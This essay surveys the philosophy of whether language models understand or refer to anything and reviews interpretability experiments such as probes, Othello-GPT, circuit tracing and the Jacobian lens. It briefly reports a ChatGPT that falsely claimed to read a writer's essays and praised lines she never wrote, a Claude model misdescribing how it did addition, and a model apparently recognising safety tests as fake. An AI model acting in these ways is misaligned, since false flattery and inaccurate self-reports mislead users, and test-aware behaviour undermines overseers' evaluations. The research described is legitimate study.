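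Computer scientists have used the same idea to match the vocabularies of two languages. They train one set of word vectors on each language, without a dictionary or translated texts, and then rotate one set until it lines up with the other. Bender and Koller knew of translation systems that learned this way. They accepted that such a system would seem to contradict their conclusion if it became as accurate as one trained on real translations. Bender and Koller would then have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding either language.

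Søgaard's argument also applies to another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model learns from a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing shows which words go with which pictures. Bender and Koller say it would be ridiculous to ask this model how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. If Søgaard is right, the task is difficult but not ridiculous, because the model could look for the arrangement of picture features that best fits its arrangement of words. Researchers can measure how alike the two arrangements are.

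One difficulty is that a structure may fit the world in several ways. If the three towns were all 30 kilometres apart, all six ways of assigning the names would fit equally well. Larger structures are usually less regular, but there are many more ways to assign their names. Ten names can be assigned to ten dots in 3,628,800 ways, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the world. If any relation counts, any collection with enough members has the required structure. For example, we can take three pebbles and call the first two "20 apart", the second and third "30 apart", and the first and third "40 apart". The letters then fit the pebbles as well as they fit the towns. To rule this out, someone has to say that the numbers stand for distance,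 which already connects words to the world. Søgaard can reply that only real similarities count, such as those that eyes and cameras detect. That seems reasonable, but the text doesn't supply the restriction.

The example also gave you the map, whereas a text-only model has only the letters. Somebody else could match the model's vectors to the world, but that doesn't mean the model has done so. Even a perfect match might be an accident. If a novelist's map of an invented island happened to have exactly the shape of a real one, it still wouldn't be a map of the real island, because the novelist had no connection to it. With text about real towns, though, the match isn't an accident, because the people who wrote it had visited the towns or heard about them from somebody who had.

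### Reference through a community of speakers

Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a computational linguist, make this history the main point in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They start from an idea that Saul Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano know only that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. In fact Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Yet people who say "Peano discovered the axioms" are saying something false about Peano, not something true about Dedekind. The name refers to Peano because people have handed it on, from one speaker to the next, since somebody gave it to him. From this Mandelkern and Linzen argue:

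1. A speaker can refer to something without ever having perceived it and without knowing much that is true about it.
2. What matters is that the speaker's use of the word descends in the right way from other people's use of it.
3. A language model gets its words from texts by people whose words refer.

Therefore the words a model produces may refer as well.

This view responds to the octopus argument. The octopus has never seen a coconut, but most people who talk about the Andromeda galaxy have never seen it either. Bender and Koller treat the telegraph messages as mere patterns, but on this view a message also has a history that connects it with coconuts. If waves happened to leave marks in the sand that looked like the word "Spain", the marks would not refer to Spain, because they would have no such history.

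The argument is weakest on what "in the right way" requires. Kripke thought that anyone who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet pig is not referring to the emperor when they call the pig. A model that does not intend to defer to other speakers might fail this condition, even if it always puts the name in the right place.

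Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think chatbots probably lack such intentions. A person who intends to tell you something has a particular message in mind and is committed to getting it across. A chatbot's training scores pieces of text, and the scores need not correspond to any message. Training on human preferences might simply favour agreeing. If the user says P, the model might then answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right.

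Yet Stone and Stojnić think the outputs have meaning, since otherwise nobody could call them false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to an agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, and it praised lines she had never written. Anyone who objects that these statements were untrue has to take them to mean what they ordinarily mean.

Stone and Stojnić resolve the conflict by denying that a particular utterance needs an intention behind it. People often produce words they don't intend. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still said "bat". If a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child, a nurse who carries out a test at four has still followed the message. In their view, a word's identity depends on the process that selected it and the history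 linking that process to earlier uses. They argue that language models can have both, since training leads a model to represent the "racket" that means a noise differently from the one used in tennis.

The doctor's case differs from a chatbot's because the doctor meant something by the message, even though it was the wrong one, and learned the words as someone who meant things. So the case doesn't show that a system that has never intended anything can speak a language. Still, the argument shows that a sentence can have a meaning its producer didn't have in mind, which weakens the view that a model's outputs are meaningless because it has no intentions.

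Settling whether a chatbot's words have meaning would not necessarily settle whether it understands them. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and do not claim that chatbots understand anything. Searle could agree that the words have meaning, since he allowed that the symbols in his Chinese room have derived meaning.

### Cappelen and Dever go "whole hog"

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that understands, believes, wants and intends things. Their claim does not cover consciousness.

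Cappelen and Dever think that most people start in the wrong place, either with the low-level details ("it only predicts the next word") or with a favourite theory of the mind. Describing a human being as only a collection of cells firing would make understanding look just as unlikely. They start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions. They then argue that answering questions well takes knowledge, that knowing something involves believing it, and that acting on beliefs takes goals and intentions. Critics often point to the system's mistakes, or to something it lacks, such as a body. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also make mistakes, and that for many of the missing things, there are people who lack them too and still have minds.

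Cappelen and Dever are right that "it only predicts the next word" does not settle anything, because it describes the task without specifying what a network must do to succeed at it. But their starting point, that chatbots answer questions, is also open to dispute. In Searle's story, the people outside call the man's slips of paper "answers", and part of what Searle denies is that they are answers in the full sense. We also say that a search "found" three hotels without meaning that the search engine knows anything about hotels. Cappelen and Dever argue that talk of chatbots answering questions is not loose in this way, and such talk does explain and predict a great deal. But McCarthy defended attributing beliefs to machines on much the same grounds, and Searle replied that a useful description may still be only a description.

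Stone and Stojnić also object that Cappelen and Dever don't explore what communicative intentions a chatbot has, if it has any, given what we know of how it works. One could try to answer this by looking for states inside a model that represent a goal and control what it writes, which would take experiments as well as conversation.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They think that language models avoid the problem of connecting symbols to the world without solving it, because the models work on text that people have already made meaningful.

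They set out their view in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. One series of arrows starts with a person who has a question, *h*. It runs through the texts that the person consults and ends with a set of propositions about the world, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). Another runs from the same question through a prompt and a trained model to a string of tokens, which a person then interprets as a set of propositions, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

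*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

This means that a well-informed person could have got everything in the answer from reliable sources. Anything extra counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. In one case, a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answered a question about how to write computer code. This counts as a failure because nothing in the company's own material supported the answer.

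Floridi and colleagues' diagram also has an arrow from the person straight to the world, which stands for experience. The model's route has no such arrow, so they argue that a model learns only how people describe the world. It produces "Paris is the capital of France" because people often write that, and they often write it because it is true. The model depends on other people's contact with Paris and has had none itself. They make the same objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, and to Piantadosi and Hill, whose conceptual roles they regard as shadows of human ones.

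The mathematics clearly defines a sound answer, but it does not prove the claim about grounding. The missing arrow depends on a decision about what counts as contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen could draw another arrow, from Paris through the people who have written about it to the model's weights, and say that most of us are connected to Peano in a similar way. Floridi and colleagues would answer that a person who relies on other people's words for Peano has first-hand experience of plenty of other things. That difference is real, but it does not settle how much first-hand experience a speaker needs.

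Floridi and colleagues also deny that pictures, tools or a robot's sensors would be enough to give a language model grounding. They argue that a photograph is another thing people made, a web search returns more text, and a robot only processes data from its sensors. But a brain also has only signals from the eyes and skin to work with. They say that a person has experience of the world, whereas a robot has representations of it. If that is the difference, machines lack conscious experience rather than a causal connection to the world, and the argument has moved from what symbols refer to towards what it is like to understand them. They grant that philosophers still dispute whether a machine with a much richer connection between sensing and acting could have grounding of its own.

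### Language as a shared practice

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein doubt that meaning is a link between a word and a thing. Wittgenstein compared speaking a language to playing games, in which a word gets its meaning from how people use it and what they count as correct use.

The idea that meaning is use can support either side. According to Gvoždiak, Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that meaning rests on a community's norms for using words, that these norms leave traces in text, and that a model can in principle learn them. If so, there would be no grounding problem to solve. Lupyan also thinks use is what counts. His five-year-old cannot explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical but uses language very well, and he sees no reason to hold machines to a different standard. Bender and Koller had already objected to this reading of "meaning is use". They said the slogan refers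 to what people do with words when they talk to one another, not to how words are distributed in a collection of text.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Wittgenstein's idea to argue that chatbots have not joined the language game. When a person talks with a chatbot, he argues, only the person judges whether a sentence is correct, only people are responsible for what follows from it, and the sentence has no standing until somebody accepts it. A person who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and loses credit if they cannot defend it. A chatbot holds no position in which this can happen to it. Fenoglio therefore thinks that no test of a chatbot's abilities could show that it had joined the game, and that more powerful models will not change this. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

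This is a plausible account of assertion and responsibility, but understanding seems separate from both. A toddler who fetches the milk when asked understands the request long before anyone holds her responsible for what she says. Someone who silently reads a stranger's diary makes no commitments and may understand every line. These cases do not refute Fenoglio, who treats whether models understand as a secondary question, but they mean that a chatbot's lack of standing would not show that it understands nothing.

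A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that the toddler is learning from people who correct her, and that the reader of the diary once learned that way too. Training also corrects a model, especially when people rate its answers. Floridi and colleagues reply that a model which adjusts its weights after a bad rating has not understood the rating as a reason and cannot ask whether it was fair. A toddler learning her first words can do little of this either, so if understanding requires the ability to weigh reasons, she must begin to understand words much later than people usually assume.

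## What experiments find inside trained networks

Much of the argument about text-only models concerns what a network must store to predict words well. Piantadosi and Hill expect its internal states to relate to one another the way our concepts do, while Bender and Koller expect it to store only patterns of linguistic form. Researchers can test these expectations because they can record every number inside a network, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

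### Reading a network and changing it

A probe is a small program built to predict one property from a network's internal activity. To make one, researchers run thousands of inputs through the network, record the activity at some layer each time, and label each record with the correct value of that property. They train the probe to predict the label from the record alone, then test it on new records.

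The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives a score to the list of inner activities *x*:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

It multiplies each activity by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. A score above 0 means that the property is present. The seven-unit network that matched animals with their food can serve as an example. Its two middle units are on and off for "dog", off and on for "cat", and both on for "horse". A probe for "horse" can give each unit a weight of 1 and set *b* to −1.5:

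- Dog: 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it is not a horse.
- Cat: 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it is not a horse.
- Horse: 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it is a horse.

The probe is always right, although no single unit stands for a horse. It would be equally accurate if used to detect "has hooves", since the horse is the only one of the three animals with hooves. Researchers have to choose examples that separate such properties, here perhaps by adding a cow, which has hooves but is not a horse.

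A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. Suppose the network had a third middle unit that came on only for "horse", and its connections to the output units all had weights of 0. A probe could detect "horse" perfectly from this unit, but the unit would have no effect on any answer.

To find out what a network uses, researchers need to change its activity partway through and let it finish, which is called an intervention. If they switch off the original second unit while the network is working on "horse", the middle pattern becomes the one for "dog" and the network answers "bones". If they switch off the added unit, the network still answers "hay".

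A large probe may also calculate the property itself, which it could learn to do even if the network's inner activity were just a coded copy of its input. Researchers therefore compare their results with a control, such as the same probe applied to an untrained network.

### Othello from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) combined both methods in an experiment that many later researchers have built on. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record that black played on E5 therefore doesn't show what colour the disc there is ten moves later.

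Li and colleagues trained a network on games of Othello, giving it only the moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which start full. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

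To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games that weren't in its training data was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at its most accurate layer.

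| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Even an untrained network passes on some information about which squares players have filled, so probes of its activity do better than guessing. But the two-layer probe's error rate was 25.4 per cent on the untrained network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one, so training must have added something the probe could use to work out the board.

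Next, Li and colleagues edited the inner board by adjusting the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment in later layers, which otherwise drew on information about the original board. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. Predictions made without the edit would have averaged 2.68 mistakes against the same edited boards.

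In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board, and the network averaged only 0.06 mistakes. This is the paper's best evidence that the network used its inner board, because it could not have been recalling what usually followed such a position.

Because the linear probes had done poorly, a sceptic could compare the board to the jet streams in a climate model. An expert can find jet streams in the model's output, but no part of the model stands for them, and nobody would say that the model understands them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the earlier probes had used the wrong labels. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, so what matters at each step is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. When they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours"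 instead of "black" and "white", linear probes read the board almost perfectly. A linear probe can only add up activities, so it could hardly have worked out the results of twenty moves by itself.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that the network seems to rely less on its inner board towards the end of a game, when few squares remain, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then. Nanda and colleagues also noticed this limit. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

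If the man in Searle's room did Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, he would see only columns of numbers. A visitor with the right probe could read the state of the board from those numbers. The visitor could also change some of the numbers to flip a disc, and the next moves the man calculated would fit the new board. The numbers could therefore represent the board even though the man did not know he was playing a game.

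### What commands do to a robot

The board in Othello is simple to work out from the moves. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a network could learn what programs do. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns left or right, and picks up or puts down markers. Each training text contained five pairs of starting and resulting grids, written as tokens, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The texts never showed where the robot was partway through the program.

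Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million weights on 500,000 such texts. By the end, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids. In the first half of training, it mostly produced repetitive programs, and only about 10 per cent were correct. Its programs then became much more varied, but still only a quarter were correct. Nearly all the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter of training.

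Probes were used on the network as it wrote a program, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes became more accurate as the network got better at writing correct programs. But the network might only have stored the starting grids and the commands so far, with the probe computing what the commands did.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn right" meant "turn left" and vice versa. In another, every command had a new meaning, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They recalculated the robot's positions under the new meanings and trained new probes to read these positions from the same inner activity. If the network had stored only a list of commands, a probe should have been able to learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

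| Accuracy for the robot's current state (%) | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings, which suggests that the network's activity contained information about what the commands actually did. The gap was smallest for the most powerful probe, as expected if that probe can work out more of the answer itself. Most of the 82.3 per cent therefore can't simply be credited to the network. Jin and Rinard did not edit the network's representation of the robot's position to see whether the program changed, so their result is better evidence that the network contained the information than that it used it.

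The network had no special equipment, so the experiment still counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a model would need such equipment to learn what code means from tests. However, the grids were also text, unlike physical objects such as coconuts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In both experiments, the researchers already knew what to look for. A general language model represents far more things than it has units, so each unit usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. To separate these patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. They call these items features and name each one after the inputs that activate it.

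Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 study in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Dretske thought a state with many different causes was more plausibly about what those causes had in common. The bridge feature has many such causes, and it also affects what the model writes.

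In 2025, Anthropic's researchers began tracing how features affect one another. Their method, circuit tracing, produces a graph for a single prompt, with arrows from the features for the input words, through intermediate features, to the output. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes the graph for a prompt asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the middle step rather than relying only on a stored link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

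In a similar experiment, they gave the model the prompt "the opposite of small is" and replaced its feature for opposites with one for synonyms. The model then answered "little" instead of "large". They also gave the model the same prompt in three languages, and it used similar circuits for each, as Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. This overlap makes it less plausible that the model learned only which words go together in each language.

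These graphs come from a simplified stand-in for the model, so researchers have to check them with interventions on the model itself. Anthropic's team reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method shows that the model sometimes works through an unstated intermediate fact, but not how often.

### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for inner states that a model is ready to put into words. They started from a theory that the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and makes a small amount of information available to all of them through a shared "workspace". As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, somebody reading a sentence has no access to the circuits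 that adjust their posture, but can describe an image that comes to mind.

Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, is based on small changes. If one of the numbers in a middle layer rises slightly, the scores of some words rise or fall, both for the next word and for later ones. The researchers measured these effects at many points in a thousand texts and averaged them. If *h* is the list of numbers at a layer and *J* is the table of average effects on the final layer, the lens calculates

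softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as the man did with his exponentials. The top words on the list are those that *h* tends to make the model more likely to output at some point. The averaging matters because a state might lead to a word in one text for reasons that do not apply in others.

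In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Its answer was just the count. While it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model was keeping track of its progress through the count.

Gurnee and colleagues report that when they suppressed the states the lens picked out, the model still wrote fluently and followed what it read, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised it was being tested. Removing these states could bring out harmful behaviour not seen before.

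So the model uses the same states for what it might output and for reasoning that it does not write out. This fits the idea that a thinker can use a concept for many purposes, unlike an isolated association between two words.

The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers also say that a language model lacks some features of the brain's supposed workspace, such as signals that loop back to earlier stages. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, discussed the work with a member of the research team several times while it was in progress, and some of their questions led to changes (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, but most of the results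 rest on Anthropic's study of its own models.

### Comparing text with pictures

Søgaard's argument that text can narrow down what words refer to works only if the relations among words resemble the relations among things. Colour is a simple test of this. Jin and Rinard cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found that the arrangement of colour words in language models resembles the arrangement of colours on a standard map of human colour perception.

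In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader comparison, between networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images. They took about a thousand pictures with captions, gave the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each network. If four of the ten pictures nearest to a beach picture in the image network have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the beach caption in the language model, the score is 0.4. Neighbours chosen at random would score about 0.01 on average.

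Better language models generally matched the image networks more closely. The highest average score was only about 0.16, which is well above chance but means that on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared picture of the world, but they left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

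In 2025, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to match the two kinds of network without being told which words went with which pictures, much as one could label the three towns on the map from the distances between them. They succeeded for many small sets of categories. This suggests that Bender and Koller were too pessimistic about their example of a model with separate piles of text and photographs, at least for simple categories.

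The resemblance arises because the people who wrote the text could see, and they wrote about beaches and waves together because they had seen them together. The comparison is good evidence that text preserves some of the structure of what people perceive. But it doesn't show that a text-only model's states refer to beaches, because somebody other than the model did the matching, as with the map of the towns.

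### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very well without learning the structure that produced its data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes objects fall and causes tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to make Kepler's predictions would learn anything like Newton's law.

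They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to give the force on a planet, using a small number of correct examples. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

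*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law in order to predict orbits should have needed few examples to learn the new task. Instead, its forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. According to one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so it did not change with distance at all.

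For the test that produced the formulas, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from each test orbit in the further training. The network needed these because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun, so the force can't be calculated from the path alone. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so the network only had to predict how the force changes with distance. The formula was also wrong when they used pairs of bodies with similar masses. A simple program given the true masses, positions and speeds did recover Newton's law, so the task was possible.

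*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network failed and argues that the assumptions built into a network guide what kind of world model it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite a supporting case in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The failure is therefore not evidence that no network could learn the law, but it does show that a network can predict accurately without learning why things happen, even after training on 20 billion tokens.

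### Patchwork rules

Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on a hundred examples at a time. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board should label both the same way. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. A second test measured whether the network treated different boards differently, and training on Othello lowered that score from 0.843 to 0.624.

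A network later trained to draw the whole board often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the board it drew were still correct. It had recovered enough of the board to do its original task, but often only that much.

This finding is compatible with that of Li and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues' edits showed that Othello-GPT uses an inner board to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that such networks do not readily use the board to learn something new. A hundred examples might also be too few for a network to connect a new task with an inner state it does have. Together, the results best support the conclusion that the inner board is real but closely tied to listing legal moves.

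In a 2024 LessWrong post, jylin04 and colleagues found that an Othello network works out the state of its board with many narrow rules, which apply only to particular squares and arrangements of discs. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rules in language models doing arithmetic, and both groups called them a "bag of heuristics". Anthropic found something similar when it traced the circuits Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

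A patchwork of shortcuts can still contain real knowledge, and people also use shortcuts for sums they have practised. But a person who understands addition can usually fall back on the general method when a shortcut fails. A network with only shortcuts may go wrong on cases they don't cover. Researchers therefore have to test a network on unfamiliar cases to tell whether it has learned the general method or only shortcuts.

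Training sometimes replaces memorised examples with a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz recount how a researcher discovered this by accident after leaving a training run going over a holiday. The network had memorised its examples long before and seemed to have stopped improving, but then it suddenly began to solve new problems correctly. Researchers call this "grokking", and measures of a network's complexity typically fall when it happens. The networks in these studies learn small tasks, such as addition on a clock face, so it remains unclear how often anything like this happens in a large language model.

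### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that these findings should change the question from whether models understand to what kind of understanding they have. They start from the view, common among philosophers who write about understanding, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
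- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule, as happens in grokking.

They add that a model can have all of these and still rely on crude shortcuts, sometimes for the same task. By this scheme, Vafa and colleagues' orbit network lacks a principled understanding of gravity, however accurate its predictions are.

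The scheme is useful because it makes disagreements testable. The claim that a model is no better than Block's table of conversations is a claim about how the model works, and it is false for the networks that researchers have edited. When researchers change one disc on Othello-GPT's inner board, its whole set of predicted moves changes to fit the new position. Making the same change in a table would require rewriting a separate entry for every game.

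A defender of Searle can accept all of this and reject the first step. On Searle's view, a connection between two states of a machine is only something that happens in it, and grasping a connection requires a mind. He would say that the researchers give the states their meaning by reading them as "mine", "yours" and "Texas", just as people outside the room give its symbols their meaning. Beckmann and Queloz reply to the sceptic about jet streams partly by pointing out that the inner board has a simple form that people can recognise. That reply is weak against Searle, because a state can be easy for us to interpret without having any meaning independent of us.

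Their appeal to interventions is stronger. When Li and colleagues altered the pattern inside the network that stood for a disc, so as to turn the disc over, the network's moves changed, whatever anyone called the pattern. This counts against the idea that the network's inner structure exists only in our description of it, as Searle said of a wall whose molecules can be described as running Wordstar. But Searle could reply that a thermostat's metal strip also has real effects without understanding temperature.

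The effects of Othello-GPT's internal states do not settle what those states are about. A card game could have the same rules under different names, with 60 cards in place of the squares. Its transcripts could be identical to the Othello transcripts, and training on them would produce an identical network. Every probe and edit would give the same result, so these methods can't show that the states are about squares rather than cards. A program generated most of the Othello transcripts by playing random games, without a physical board.

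Someone who accepts Dretske's theory would look at the network's history, which researchers can also study. They can save copies of a network during training, as Jin and Rinard did, and look for when a state began to carry information and when it began to affect the output. If the state gained its effects because of the information it carried, it would meet Dretske's condition for having a meaning of its own. But the experiment could not show that Dretske's condition is correct. Searle would expect the same measurements and still deny that the network had original intentionality.

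Probes and interventions can show whether a network has an inner model of something, whether it uses that model, and how well the model carries over to new tasks. People who think such a network could understand and people who deny it agree on what these experiments would find, so the results can't settle whether the model means anything to the network itself.

These experiments also don't show whether a network feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues say that the workspace they describe concerns only which information a model can report and reason with, and they take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's post concludes that the results neither show that Claude has experiences nor rule it out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens also showed the words "thoughts" and "consciousness". But the prompt had asked it to introspect, and people use those words when they write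 about introspection, so the words would probably appear in a model trained on such writing whether or not it felt anything.
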